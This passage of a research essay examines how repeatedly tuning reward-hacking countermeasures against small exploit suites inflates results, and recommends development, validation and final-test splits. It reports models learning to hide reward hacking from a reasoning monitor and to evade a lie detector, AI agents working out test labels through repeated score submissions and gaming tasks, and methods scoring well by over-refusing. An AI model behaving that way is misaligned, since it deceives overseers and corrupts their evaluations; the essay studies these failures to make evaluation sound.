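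The number of classes may matter too. In *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) studied an attacker who sees only total scores and knows nothing about the right answers. A wrong guess reveals the right answer when there are two classes, but rules out only one possibility when there are 1,000. They proved that when k is small compared with n/m, k checks on n items with m classes inflate the score by at most about √(k/(mn)), ignoring logarithmic factors. The attacker therefore needs at least on the order of m times as many checks to inflate the score by the same amount.

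The protection weakens when the attacker already has a good model. The most effective attack Feldman and colleagues devised for ImageNet considered only the two classes that an existing model rated most likely for each image, which made the problem nearly binary again. It still gained only about 3 points from 5,000 checks. Feldman and colleagues suggest treating n as the number of hard items and m as the number of plausible answers to each.

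### Language models and contamination

Image classifiers were trained on a fixed set of images, so their builders could be fairly sure that it didn't include the test images. Language models are trained on much of the public internet, which includes many benchmarks. *Toward a theory of Evaluability* (2026) accepts the reassuring reading of the image studies but judges the risk of contamination to be much larger for language models. A language model's score can therefore drop on a fresh test because the old test was in its training data, a cause that was unlikely in the image studies.

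The best-known rebuilt language benchmark is GSM1k, a set of new problems modelled on GSM8K, a widely used test of school arithmetic. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) introduced it. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new problems and treats this as direct proof that training and test data overlapped. Contamination is a plausible cause, but the drop alone does not prove it, because developers had also tuned against GSM8K and the new problems might be harder. Comparing models of similar ability can help distinguish contamination from a harder test, which should lower all their scores by similar amounts, while contamination should mostly affect the models that trained on leaked problems.

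Other experiments show directly that exposure to test questions can raise scores. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) put copies of MATH, a set of competition problems, into the training data of small language models. With a single copy, the models did better than the estimated limit for any amount of training on clean data. The largest had 344 million parameters, so the size of the effect may differ in current systems. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) hid parts of test questions and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to fill them in. All three guessed correctly substantially more often on existing benchmarks than on newly generated questions. That suggests they had seen the old questions, and tuning by researchers would not explain the difference.

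A steady score on a fresh copy of a benchmark is weak evidence that a model is uncontaminated. *CleanScore* (2026) audits benchmarks by rewording their questions. One of its models had learned nearly a fifth of the leaked items but did no better on the original wording, because what it had learned carried over to the reworded questions. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) describes a case in which even completely new items do not help, because the training data contain so many items of the same pattern that the model can skip the intended reasoning. Similarly, a model that has seen hundreds of published examples of editable test files could recognise even a newly written one in an exploit suite.

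Statistical tests for contamination have the same problem as rebuilt benchmarks. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) found that one leading method raises false alarms when the comparison items differ in distribution from the suspect ones. An easy way to avoid this is to make the comparison set at the start instead of trying to imitate the benchmark later. *Excess Separability* (2026) advises benchmark creators to publish a matched twin, so that random assignment guarantees the two sets are alike. MATH and MMLU, two of the most popular language benchmarks, have no such twin.

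### Whether the findings carry over to exploit suites

Exploit suites differ from these benchmarks mainly in size. Roelofs and colleagues recommend 10,000 examples, while the suites described earlier have between 89 and about 750 problems, and even fewer distinct flaws. The Kaggle contest with brain recordings is a closer parallel than ImageNet, because its test set of about 4,000 examples came from only seven people and the organisers split the data by person instead of at random. Roelofs and colleagues reasonably excluded it, since the gap between its public and private scores may reflect differences between people more than adaptive overfitting. Developers of countermeasures can't exclude the corresponding differences between exploit types, because they hold out some types in order to predict behaviour on others.

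Some small tests elsewhere have been used heavily. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) recounts that the private test for ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles, had 100 tasks, and that its organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on it by 2024. The organisers acknowledged a real risk of overfitting. Overfitting is also hard to confirm or rule out with a small fresh set. On *MS MARCO* (2021), a benchmark for ranking search results, the system that led on 5,793 public queries came third or fourth on average on 45 private ones. This could be overfitting, but with only 45 queries it could easily be noise.

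The yes-or-no outcome of an exploit test is less worrying than the theory suggests. A suite that records only whether the model hacked has two classes, the case in which Feldman and colleagues found overfitting easiest. But some of the Kaggle contests also had two classes. One, which asked entrants to tell dogs from cats, had 3,750 public test images and 1,225 submissions, and it was not among the five outliers. The number of classes limits how much a deliberate attacker can extract from the test set, and ordinary entrants apparently extracted far less.

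Similarity between variants should help a team that is tuning one countermeasure, but it cannot make up for the lack of data. In the running example, if all 40 variants agreed with each other on 85% of the 600 episodes, the inflation from episode noise alone would fall from 4.0 points to about 2.4. The variants may not agree even that often, because a language model may hack in one attempt at a task and not in the next, whereas an image classifier normally gives the same answer each time it sees an image. If a variant has a 30% chance of hacking on every task, two runs of the same variant will agree on only 58% of episodes.

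The cases differ more in how researchers learn from the test. Kaggle entrants saw one number per submission. Image researchers could examine the test images their models got wrong, but understanding a few mistakes among tens of thousands of images hardly changes the score. A team that reads transcripts from only 12 exploit types can respond to the failures in every one. The team also has a complete log of what it has tried. Mania and colleagues cite a result by Zrnic and Hardt that gives better guarantees for researchers who make little use of old results. That describes a scattered community better than a single team with such a log. In the team's favour, it checks the test only 40 times, while a popular benchmark is checked thousands of times.

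Separate scores for each exploit type weaken Blum and Hardt's reassurance about researchers who react only to clear new records. With 12 scores, a variant can set a record on one type, or on some weighted average of types, without having the best overall rate. Allouah and Duchi (2026) proved in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that this matters if people may compare models under any weighting of the scores. For a fixed number of scores, the test size required to keep the best results accurate grows only with the logarithm of the number of checks, k. Once the number of scores exceeds some constant times log k, the required size grows with √k, as in the worst case for adaptive reuse. With 40 checks, the natural logarithm of k is 3.7, so 12 scores could exceed that threshold, although the theorem does not give the constant.

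Allouah and Duchi also attacked four language-model benchmarks that each report five to ten scores. Their attacker submitted thousands of random mixtures of two models' answers, then combined the promising ones into a final entry. When the attacker saw the separate scores of every mixture that no earlier entry had beaten on every score, the final entry ranked first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 95% of trials. The rate was 49% when the attacker saw only new records in the overall average. Nobody tuning a countermeasure behaves like this attacker, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development causes this problem. But the reassuring studies of image benchmarks and Kaggle mostly concern tests with a single headline score, so they provide little evidence about a team that works from a table of 12 scores.

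Fregonara and colleagues found that the ranking held when all the models had been tuned on the same test set, but they warn that a model tuned on the test set has an unfair advantage over one that was not. On MRPC, this advantage was larger than the gap between most neighbours in the ranking. Papers on countermeasures often make this unequal comparison, testing a method that its developers refined across 40 checks against an untreated model, or a rival's method, that they ran only once. These papers also usually claim a particular reduction in hacking, which depends on absolute scores, and those fell in nearly every rebuilt benchmark.

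## Choosing between methods with a test compared with training on it

A team that tunes a countermeasure by hand uses the held-out suite to choose between methods but never trains on it. Some writers on AI safety think choosing with a test is very different from training on it, while others see a difference of degree. Their dispute is about tests for misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour that conflict with what a model's developers intended. Reward hacking is one form of misalignment, so the arguments also apply to exploit suites.

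### MacDermott's argument

In March 2025, Matt MacDermott argued that choosing between methods with a test is sharply different from training on it. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a 2026 essay on training models against detectors of bad behaviour, restates his example. A developer has a list of training ideas, of which 10% produce an aligned model and 90% a misaligned one. The developer also has a test that is right 90% of the time for both kinds of model. However, a small change to the weights of any misaligned model that fails the test would make it pass and leave it misaligned.

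A developer can save the test for the end of training. The developer picks an idea at random and trains a model with it. If the model fails the test, the developer discards it and draws another idea. Out of 1,000 models, 100 would be aligned, and 90 of those would pass. Of the 900 misaligned models, 90 would also pass. A model that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned, and the developer needs five or six attempts on average to get a model that passes.

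The developer could instead penalise failure during training. Gradient descent, which adjusts a model's weights in small steps to improve its training score, can then easily avoid the penalty by moving each failing model to a nearby version that passes. Almost every model passes, but the chance that a model is aligned may stay near 10%. MacDermott treats the 50% as arithmetic but the 10% as a guess, since nobody can be sure what path gradient descent would take.

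MacDermott also imagines two people who each want to give £1 million to a French speaker. One stops strangers in the street and asks them to translate a sentence, and the first to succeed probably speaks French. The other puts up a poster with the sentence and the prize on it, so people who speak no French look up the answer before they arrive.

Experiments support the guess about gradient training in some conditions and not in others. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes how Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on coding tasks against a monitor that checked its written reasoning for reward hacking. The model learned to hack without making this obvious in its reasoning. But the monitor had no access to the model's actions, which made it unusually easy to hide the intention. The research organisation FAR trained models against a lie detector. When the detector caught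 fewer than about 70% of lies, the models learned to evade it and lied more than 85% of the time. They lied less than 25% of the time when it caught more than about 80%, or when training kept them close to an honest starting model. So training on a test can work if the test is hard enough to get around, but MacDermott's example assumes a test that is easy to get around.

### Resubmitting a method that failed

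The 50% figure holds only if the developer draws ideas without regard to earlier scores and tests each model once. MacDermott concedes that real validation is a smarter search than this. Someone building an image classifier uses earlier scores to decide what to try next, and usually wants the highest score possible instead of stopping at the first pass, so they can overfit to the validation set. MacDermott still considers such a search much closer to random drawing than to gradient descent, and observes that it causes far less overfitting in practice. The studies of old image benchmarks mostly support this, although their test sets were much larger than any exploit suite.

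Testing more than once can do more damage. Suppose the developer may resubmit a failing method, up to ten submissions in all, and accepts it the first time it passes. (Some automated research agents have resubmitted unchanged methods.) If the test's errors are independent, a misaligned model passes at least once with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. An aligned model is almost certain to pass at least once, so the chance that a passing model is aligned is

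0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.65) ≈ 15%

| Submissions allowed | Chance that a misaligned model passes at least once | Chance that a passing model is aligned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 50% |
| 2 | 19% | 37% |
| 3 | 27% | 29% |
| 5 | 41% | 21% |
| 10 | 65% | 15% |
| 20 | 88% | 11% |

Ten submissions remove most of the benefit of testing, even though the developer never trained on the test. The harm comes from stopping at the first pass and ignoring earlier failures, not from repeating the test. If the developer instead ran the test ten times on every model and accepted only those that passed at least six times, more than 99% of the accepted models would be aligned.

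The assumption of independent errors fits luck in the sampled episodes better than it fits a method's match with the 12 exploit types. Each check of an unchanged method uses new episodes, but in the running example this typically moves the overall hacking rate by only about 2 points, which matters mainly for methods close to the pass mark. The match with the exploit types stays the same unless the team changes something, such as the data mix or the random seed used in training. If a revision reshuffles the model's scores on the 12 types without changing its real tendency to hack, it is effectively a resubmission, although the team will log it as a new variant.

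### Correlated ideas and low base rates

One objection to MacDermott's argument is that real training ideas tend to succeed or fail together, because many would work if alignment is easy and almost none would if it is hard.

Testing ideas until one passes can greatly reduce the chance that the chosen model is aligned. Suppose there is a 20% chance that half the ideas on a developer's list work and an 80% chance that none do. On average, 10% of ideas work, and if the first one tried passes the test, it has a 50% chance of being good. But a developer who keeps trying ideas until one passes will end up with an aligned model only 18% of the time, because when no idea works, the search continues until a misaligned model passes by chance. If the first five ideas fail and the sixth passes, the chance that the sixth model is aligned is about 6%.

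The reply to this objection is that testing is useful only when some ideas work and others don't, which is probably the case even if alignment is easy. In the example, 18% is still better than the 10% the developer would get without a test. For countermeasures the objection is quite strong, because 40 variants of one penalty method have much more in common than 40 separate ideas would. *When is it Better to Train on the Alignment Proxy?* (2025), a response to MacDermott by the pseudonymous writer dil-leik-og, makes this point. Successive training runs may differ only in a few settings, so each failure should lower the developer's estimate of the whole approach.

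Another objection is that the starting rate may be far below 10% and the test much weaker. MacDermott accepts this and works out a case in which 1% of ideas succeed and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones. A pass then raises the chance of alignment from 1% to 2%. Several weak tests could together match a strong one if their errors were independent, since each pass would double the odds. It would take seven passes to bring the chance above 50%. Exploit types written by one team probably share some blind spots, so 12 types are likely to provide fewer than 12 independent tests.

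### Which tests to keep in reserve

The response by dil-leik-og also denies that there is a sharp line between training and validation. It starts from Bayes' rule, the same rule that gives MacDermott's 50%:

odds of alignment after a pass = [P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | misaligned)] × odds of alignment before the test

Both factors depend on how the developer trains the models. Training on the test usually lowers the first factor, because more misaligned models learn to pass. But it may raise the second, because some models become aligned that otherwise wouldn't. In MacDermott's example the first factor is 9 and the second is 1/9, which gives even odds. If training on the test made every model pass, the first factor would fall to 1 and the developer would learn nothing from a pass. The developer would still have a better than 50% chance of getting an aligned model if more than half the models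 were aligned.

Which strategy is better therefore depends on the test, and dil-leik-og rejects any blanket rule for or against training on an alignment test. The choice also depends on budget, because a developer who can afford only one or two large training runs can't discard models until one passes, and may prefer to train on the test to improve the odds on the first attempt.

The response recommends using good tests on throwaway runs to identify bad training ideas, then dropping those ideas and not just the models they produced. This is a sensible way to develop a better countermeasure, but it is adaptive reuse, so the developer needs a different test to measure how well the chosen countermeasure works. The response acknowledges that training on a test makes it a worse measure, and raises the question of which tests developers should train on and which they should hold in reserve.

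*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* adds that how held out a test is depends on how much its failures overlap with those of the tests used in training. For example, a developer can train against a frozen probe (a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity) and then fit a new one for the final evaluation. According to the essay, this should work fairly well. Neel Nanda, whom it quotes, is more worried about refitting the probe every 100 steps during training, since this might teach the model to keep its internal activity unreadable to probes in general.

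A reserve exploit suite that repeats the same flaws in new wording gives less protection than one with different flaws. A team could measure the overlap between two suites by training against one and recording how much worse the other becomes at detecting the remaining hacking. For several alignment failures, including reward hacking, the AI company Anthropic has used some benchmarks for hill-climbing (repeatedly changing a method to raise its score) and held out others.

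### Selection and gradient training against the same score

MacDermott's models either pass or fail, but a hacking rate is a graded score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) compared selection with gradient training on such a score, using reward models, which rate a language model's answers. A 6-billion-parameter reward model stood in for true human preferences, and smaller "proxy" models learned to imitate its ratings from examples.

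The researchers then optimised against the proxies in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is selected. In reinforcement learning, the proxy score serves as the reward. With both methods, the true score could rise at first and then fall as optimisation continued, while the proxy score kept rising.

To measure how far each method moved the model's behaviour from its starting point, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n sampling they calculated it as

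KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

which *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) describes as an upper bound. Choosing the best of 40 answers gives at most 2.7, and choosing the best of 60,000, the largest number in the experiment, gives only about 10. Selection stays close to the starting model because every candidate comes from that model. In reinforcement learning each step changes the model that the previous step produced, and the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

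Writing d for the square root of the divergence, the true scores fitted these curves:

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Reinforcement learning needed more divergence than selection to either improve or damage the true score. The two methods looked much more alike when compared at equal proxy scores. Reinforcement learning had a larger gap between proxy and true scores at first, and later reached a higher peak in the true score.

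This is evidence against a difference in kind between choosing with a test and training on it, at least for graded scores. Selecting from a few candidates does little damage largely because it can't raise the proxy score very far, and a search large enough to raise it further causes the same problem as training. The comparison with tuning countermeasures is loose, since Gao and colleagues selected single answers, while a team tuning a countermeasure selects whole training methods.

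Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, give an upper limit on how much selection can achieve. In their mathematical model, a method that moves a divergence of K from its starting point can raise the true reward by at most σ√(2K) on average, where σ is the standard deviation of the candidates' rewards. In experiments, they also found that optimising against a reward model behaves much like choosing among independent random draws using noisy comparisons.

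They trace the √K to earlier research on selection bias in adaptive data analysis. In that research, σ is the measurement error, and the formula gives an upper limit on how far a selected result overstates the truth. For the best of 40 variants, the limit is 2.3σ, slightly above the 2.16σ in the running example for 40 equally good variants.

The limit is much higher for a team that builds each variant on the last. If the team makes 40 small changes and uses the suite to decide whether to keep each one, it could finish with any of 2⁴⁰ methods. K can then be as large as 40 ln 2, or about 28, which raises the limit to 7.4σ. An ordinary team would fall far short of this limit, because many of its decisions would reflect real improvements and it would not exploit measurement error efficiently in all the others.

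### Where tuning by hand lies

Tuning a countermeasure by hand lies between random drawing and gradient training. It is closer to random drawing if the team runs the suite only a few times, trains every variant from the same base model and has reasons for its changes that don't come from the suite. A writer on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, defends tuning by hand when the test is a misalignment detector. The writer expects that trying several plausible approaches and keeping those that look better would work better than gradient training against the detector, but grants that it would still make the detector less likely to work, "potentially much less likely".

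Building each variant on the previous winner makes the process more like training. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) studies a similar process across generations of models. It treats alignment tests as selection pressure because a model's results affect whether developers reuse its data or architecture in the next generation. The paper warns that this pressure can favour models that only appear aligned.

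Detailed feedback makes choosing between methods with a test more like training on it. In gradient training, every weight gets a signal about which way to move. Separate hacking rates and transcripts give a researcher similar guidance, while a single overall rate gives almost none. The team that read transcripts and added training tasks to penalise stalling passed information from the suite into the reward, so gradient descent then optimised the model against something very similar to the test. This resembles MacDermott's poster, with the researcher telling the model what is on the test.

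Adding those tasks may still be the best way to stop a model from stalling, but the stalling environments then no longer test how the model handles a flaw it hasn't seen in training. How much information about the suite can leak into training depends on what the team adjusts. A penalty weight is a single number, so it can carry little information about 12 exploit types, but a few hundred training tasks written in response to transcripts could reproduce most of the suite's flaws.

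## Dividing environments into development, validation and final test suites

A team can read transcripts and tune as much as it likes on some exploit environments if it keeps others for measuring the result. This takes three suites: a development suite for improving methods, a validation suite for choosing among the finished methods, and a final test suite for measuring the chosen method once.

An experiment in *cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark of how fast AI agents operate computers, shows why the final measurement matters. A coding agent looked for ways to estimate a model's score on 107 tasks by running only 32 of them. The researchers gave it results from six models. It tried 34 methods, and after each one it saw how well the method predicted each model's score from the other five models. The error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01. On a seventh model, whose results the researchers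 had withheld, the error was 3.90 points at the start and 4.00 at the end. One withheld model is a small test, but the search had clearly overfitted to the first six. A team that tunes against a handful of exploit types can overfit to them in the same way.

### Which decisions each suite may inform

| Suite | Decisions it may inform | Who may read its transcripts | Number of checks |
|---|---|---|---|
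| Development | Data mix, penalty weight, stopping point, new training tasks | Everyone on the team | As many as the team can afford |
| Validation | Which finished method goes forward | Only people who do not develop the methods | One per finalist |
| Final test | What the team reports, but nothing about the method | A colleague outside the team, to check the grading | One for the chosen method and one for each method it is compared with |

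The suites should contain different exploit types, not just different problems. Before the first check, the team groups types that closely resemble each other, such as editable test files and editable scoring scripts, and randomly assigns each group to a single suite. Keeping similar types together prevents what the team learns about one type in development from helping it on a near copy in the final test. Random assignment ensures that any difference in difficulty between suites is due to chance.

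Development scores aren't a fair basis for comparing finished methods, because a method tuned for 30 rounds will usually have a more inflated score than one tuned for five. A separate validation suite allows a fairer comparison. But choosing the method with the lowest hacking rate on the validation suite makes that rate an underestimate too, so the team needs a third suite to measure the chosen method.

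*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) used a similar division for agents that enter machine-learning competitions. The agents trained on 80% of the labelled data. Scores on another 10% guided their search, and the last 10% was used only to choose a submission after the search ended. Neither step used the competition's own test data. The agents never saw the labels outside their training data, and a separate program did all the scoring. After making these changes, Hambardzumyan and colleagues concluded that the overfitting reported for earlier agents had come mostly from noisy evaluation, such as bugs and random changes in the data split. A team testing countermeasures should therefore also keep the tasks, the grader and the number of episodes the same for every variant.

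Software enforces these limits better than instructions do. Bertran and colleagues normally kept validation examples out of their agents' workspace. When they gave agents the examples and encouraged them to exploit the data, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on untouched data at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

A final test suite becomes a validation suite if the team revises its method after a disappointing result, because the suite has then informed a decision. The team can still use it for validation, but needs a fresh suite to support its next claim.

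### The written plan and the check log

Before the final test, the team writes down everything that it could otherwise adjust after seeing the result:

- the training code, data, settings and stopping rule of the chosen method
- the number of training seeds, and a rule for averaging their results
- the definition of a hack, and the program or model that will judge it
- the number of episodes per exploit type, and how the types combine into one rate
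- the conditions under which it would exclude an environment as broken
- the methods it will compare, and the claim it wants to test

Excluding one exploit type can change the average hacking rate substantially. If the rates on four exploit types are 10%, 20%, 30% and 60%, the average is 30%. Dropping the last type as unfair lowers it to 20%. There may be a good reason to drop it, but the team should give that reason before it knows the rate.

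Some research with AI agents has put such plans into practice. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) instructs each agent to leave the final evaluation to the human operator and, if it has no validation set, to decide at the start how it will select a model. In one of the Anthropic studies described below, every agent had to write a short paper on its method before training, and the system froze the text before any results came in.

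The log has an entry for every check on every suite, including failed runs and variants that the team abandoned. For a team with 40 development checks and five finalists, some entries might look like this:

| Check | Suite | Change from the previous variant | What the developers saw | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | Development | Higher penalty weight | Rates for each type, all transcripts | Keep the higher weight |
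| 18–23 | Development | Six saved copies from one training run | Rates for each type | Stop training earlier |
| 41 | Validation | None, first finalist | Overall rate | None until all five have run |
| 46 | Final test | None, chosen method | Overall rate | Publish |

The column on what the developers saw lets a reader judge how much information could have reached the method. The six saved copies count as six checks.

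The published paper should give the number of checks on each suite and the chosen method's hacking rate on all three. It should also give the untreated model's rates, since nobody tuned that model and any change between suites must come from their difficulty or from chance. Suppose the untreated model hacks in 40% of development episodes and 44% of final episodes, while the rate with the chosen method rises from 15% to 27%. About 4 of those 12 points could reflect a harder final suite. The other 8 are a rough estimate of adaptive overfitting, with a wide margin of error if the suites are small.

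### Splitting 12 exploit types

The team in the running example could put four of its 12 exploit types in each suite. It would then check 40 variants on the development suite, five finalists on the validation suite, and the winner and the untreated model on the final suite. With 50 episodes per type, this would take 8,000 + 1,000 + 400 = 9,400 episodes, compared with the 24,000 it took to check every variant on all 12 types.

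The old procedure gave a final rate about 9 points too low. The new rate is right on average but very imprecise. With the same 15-point spread between exploit types as before, the average over four types has a standard error of 15/√4, or 7.5 points. With so few types, a 95% confidence interval extends about 24 points in each direction, so a team that measured 30% could say only that the real rate on new exploit types probably lies between 6% and 54%. The comparison with the untreated model may be more precise, since both models are tested on the same four flaws.

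The team also chooses a slightly worse method, because it compares the variants on fewer types. If the variants' true rates have a standard deviation of 3 points, the variant that scores best out of 40 on all 12 types has a true rate about 3.7 points better than average. Choosing five finalists on four types, and then a winner on another four, reduces that advantage to about 2.9 points.

Twelve held-out exploit types are too few to fill three suites well. One remedy that takes little work is to use four of the types meant for training as the development suite, though this makes the training data less varied. The 12 held-out types can then be split between validation and the final test. With four for validation and eight for the final test, the interval extends about 12.5 points in each direction. If the team can build 12 new types for the final test, the interval shrinks to about 9.5 points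 in each direction.

### Unlimited submissions to a held-out test

Two Anthropic studies let AI agents do the tuning. The agents made far more checks than most human teams could, so the studies show the effects of heavy tuning against fixed tests.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine agents, all running Claude Opus 4.6, the problem of weak-to-strong supervision. The aim is to train a strong model well using only a weaker model's labels, as a stand-in for humans supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The measure of success was the performance gap recovered:

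(strong model trained on weak labels − weak model) / (strong model trained on true labels − weak model)

A score of 0 means that the strong model did no better than its teacher, and 1 means that it did as well as it would have if trained on the true labels. On data about which chat responses people prefer, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents worked for a combined 800 hours over five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and reached 0.97.

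The 0.97 comes from a test set that the researchers call held-out. The agents never saw its labels, but they could submit predictions to a scoring server without limit and see each score. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this in effect made the test set a validation set. The agents also exploited it in ways none of the researchers had predicted. In an extreme case, an agent trained models with many random seeds, used the one with the best score to train the next generation, and repeated the process, which carried some luck on the same test items from each round into the next.

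Agents also worked out individual labels. Every question had two possible answers, so an agent could change only one answer and see whether the score rose. Agents did this for the five questions they were least sure of.

A limit on submissions helped only when it was very tight, at about 10 submissions over hundreds of hours of work. Under any practical limit, the agents used their submissions more carefully and the same exploits came back. This is unsurprising, because learning one label takes only one extra submission. A limit also does little to reduce the effect of ordinary selection, because the score inflation it causes grows slowly with the number of variants.

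The test set included items from sources outside the training data, but this did not always guard against narrow tricks. On maths problems, agents found that the most frequent answer was often correct. On coding problems, they grouped solutions by the model that had probably written them and learned which groups tended to be right. Methods that exploited these patterns also scored well on the items from other sources.

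In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the researchers tuned methods on chat data and used maths and coding to test whether the methods transferred. Anthropic reports that the best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on maths and 0.47 on coding, where it still did twice as well as the human baseline. The second-best recovered 0.75 on maths but made coding results worse. Anthropic also reports that it detected and disqualified entries that had gamed the maths and coding tasks.

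So most of the best method's gain was real, at least on maths. We can't tell from the lower coding score how much of the 0.97 came from adaptive overfitting, because coding is a different task and may suit the method less well. The transfer scores may also be a little high, because the researchers allowed changes to hyperparameters on the new data, though not to the methods.

A trial with Claude Sonnet 4 on Anthropic's production training system gave a 0.5-point improvement, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary says the trial used the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had recovered 0.78 of the gap on the chat data. They suspect the method didn't work because they extracted the model's preferences too crudely. The trial is therefore weak evidence of overfitting, but it shows that a high score on a reused test may not carry over to the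 setting that matters.

### A hidden benchmark that became a validation set

The other study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), kept its tests more separate. It used teams of five agents running Claude Opus 4.8. The paper first appeared in August 2026 under a more confident title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

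The agents worked separately on ten alignment failures:

- sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief)
- compliance with jailbreaks (harmful requests in a disguise meant to get past a model's safeguards)
- prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in the data a model processes)
- power seeking
- deception
- hallucination
- social bias
- privacy violations
- reward hacking
- concealing uncertainty

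Each method trained a small open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters for about 30 minutes on one GPU. For each failure, the agents tuned against three to five benchmarks averaging about 200 test examples each. After every attempt, they saw a score for each benchmark but no test examples. The score was the share of the gap the method closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, so a method had to improve every benchmark to score above zero.

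For each failure, the researchers hid a further benchmark from the agents that tested the same kind of misbehaviour on different material. For hallucination, for example, the tuning benchmarks covered claims based on a source document, and the hidden one covered errors in summaries. The researchers also ran audits with Petri, an open-source tool in which one language model invents a scenario and tries to draw out the bad behaviour over one, three or five turns of conversation. A judge then rates the worst behaviour from 1 to 10, where lower is safer.

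To decide which method to audit, the researchers took the leading methods on the tuning benchmarks and picked the one that scored best on the hidden benchmark. Chen and colleagues call the hidden benchmark a validation set for that choice, even though no agent had ever seen it. A test is no longer independent once anyone uses its score to make a decision. Here, the selection probably inflated the chosen method's score only slightly. If three equally good methods each have about a 50% chance of answering each question correctly on a 200-question test, the best score will overstate that method's ability by about 3 percentage points on average. With 150 such methods, it would do so by about 9 points.

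Nobody used the Petri scores to select anything, so Petri served as the final test. The paper also reports a hidden-benchmark result that does not depend on the researchers' choice. The method that ranked first on the tuning benchmarks beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures.

In another of the paper's experiments, Petri was instead the development suite. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and used Petri scores as feedback. After more than 50 attempts, it had closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. The 65% is therefore a development score and needs confirmation from another test.

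### The reward-hacking results

Anthropic reports in its summary that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap on the tuning benchmarks across the ten failures, with the 96% for reward hacking. The agents tried 44 methods while training Qwen3.5-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters. Their tuning benchmarks used multiple-choice and free-form questions to test whether the model would pursue a reward at the expense of what the user wanted, and also tested whether it would tamper with a grading rubric.

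The hidden benchmark used text adventure games from MACHIAVELLI, in which a player can often gain reward by behaving unethically. The agents' method beat the untrained model there, and the gain held on a related model twice the size. The paper shows the hidden-benchmark and Petri results for reward hacking only as bars in a chart, without numbers, so readers can't tell exactly how much of the 96% carried over. It says the winning methods beat the untrained models on Petri for almost every failure and conversation length.

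The method reduced accuracy on GSM8K, the school arithmetic test, by 10 points, the largest drop on that test among the ten winning methods. The researchers rejected methods that damaged general ability, but their tests were too small to detect a loss of less than about 11 to 13 points. The August version described the methods as preserving general capability, and the later version described them as "largely preserving" it.

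The agents also did better than human researchers on reward hacking. None of the five human proposals both passed the capability check and scored above zero. But the humans had to submit their ideas without testing them, while the agents could revise theirs after every score. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of who has better ideas.

Reward hacking is also the weakest of the ten cases for judging the effects of heavy tuning, because it has only 44 methods, compared with 151 to 221 for each of the other failures. These benchmarks also consist mostly of questions, whereas exploit suites usually give a model a task with a faulty grader. The agents were correcting a model that already misbehaved, and the researchers did not test whether the improvement would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, the stage at which reward hacking usually develops.

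### Tuning against a single benchmark

Chen and colleagues go too far in arguing that their agents could not overfit a benchmark because the agents never saw its test examples. Blum and Hardt's majority-vote construction can overfit using only total scores. Chen and colleagues' own experiments with a single tuning benchmark also show that agents can get high scores without seeing any examples and still learn something very narrow.

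In one of these experiments, a team of agents worked on prompt injection with one benchmark instead of the usual three. The team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark and 69.4% on the study's usual hidden benchmark for prompt injection. But on the two omitted benchmarks, it closed only 2.0% of the gap on one and made the model slightly worse on the other (−11.9%). If the researchers had relied on the hidden benchmark alone, they would have concluded that the method worked generally. A final test suite therefore needs several exploit types that differ from each other and from those used in development.

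A larger experiment on jailbreaks had the same problem. Three teams of eight agents trained and scored 453 methods in total, with each team tuning against a different benchmark. The median agent's best method closed 69.3%, 24.2% and 79.2% of the gap on the three benchmarks, respectively. When Chen and colleagues tested each team's winning method on three benchmarks the team had not tuned against, the average change from the untrained model was within 0.03 of zero on a scale from 0 to 1.

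These methods might still have worked on new questions from the benchmark they were tuned on, in which case they suited that kind of test and had not overfitted its particular items. The distinction matters little for a countermeasure, because its developers want it to work on exploit types they have not thought of. The results are a good argument for a varied development suite, and for a score that a method cannot raise by doing very well on one type while ignoring the rest, such as the geometric mean of the reductions in hacking on each type. With four development types, a variant that reduced hacking on three and left the fourth unchanged would score zero.

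The jailbreak teams also found that refusing more requests was an easy way to score well. On one benchmark, methods that the study rejected for refusing too many harmless requests closed 95.2% of the gap, compared with 43.1% for the methods it accepted. A countermeasure could similarly lower the model's hacking rate by making it give up on difficult tasks. Each suite should therefore include ordinary tasks without a flaw, and the team should report how many of them the model still solves.

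### Cheating by the agents

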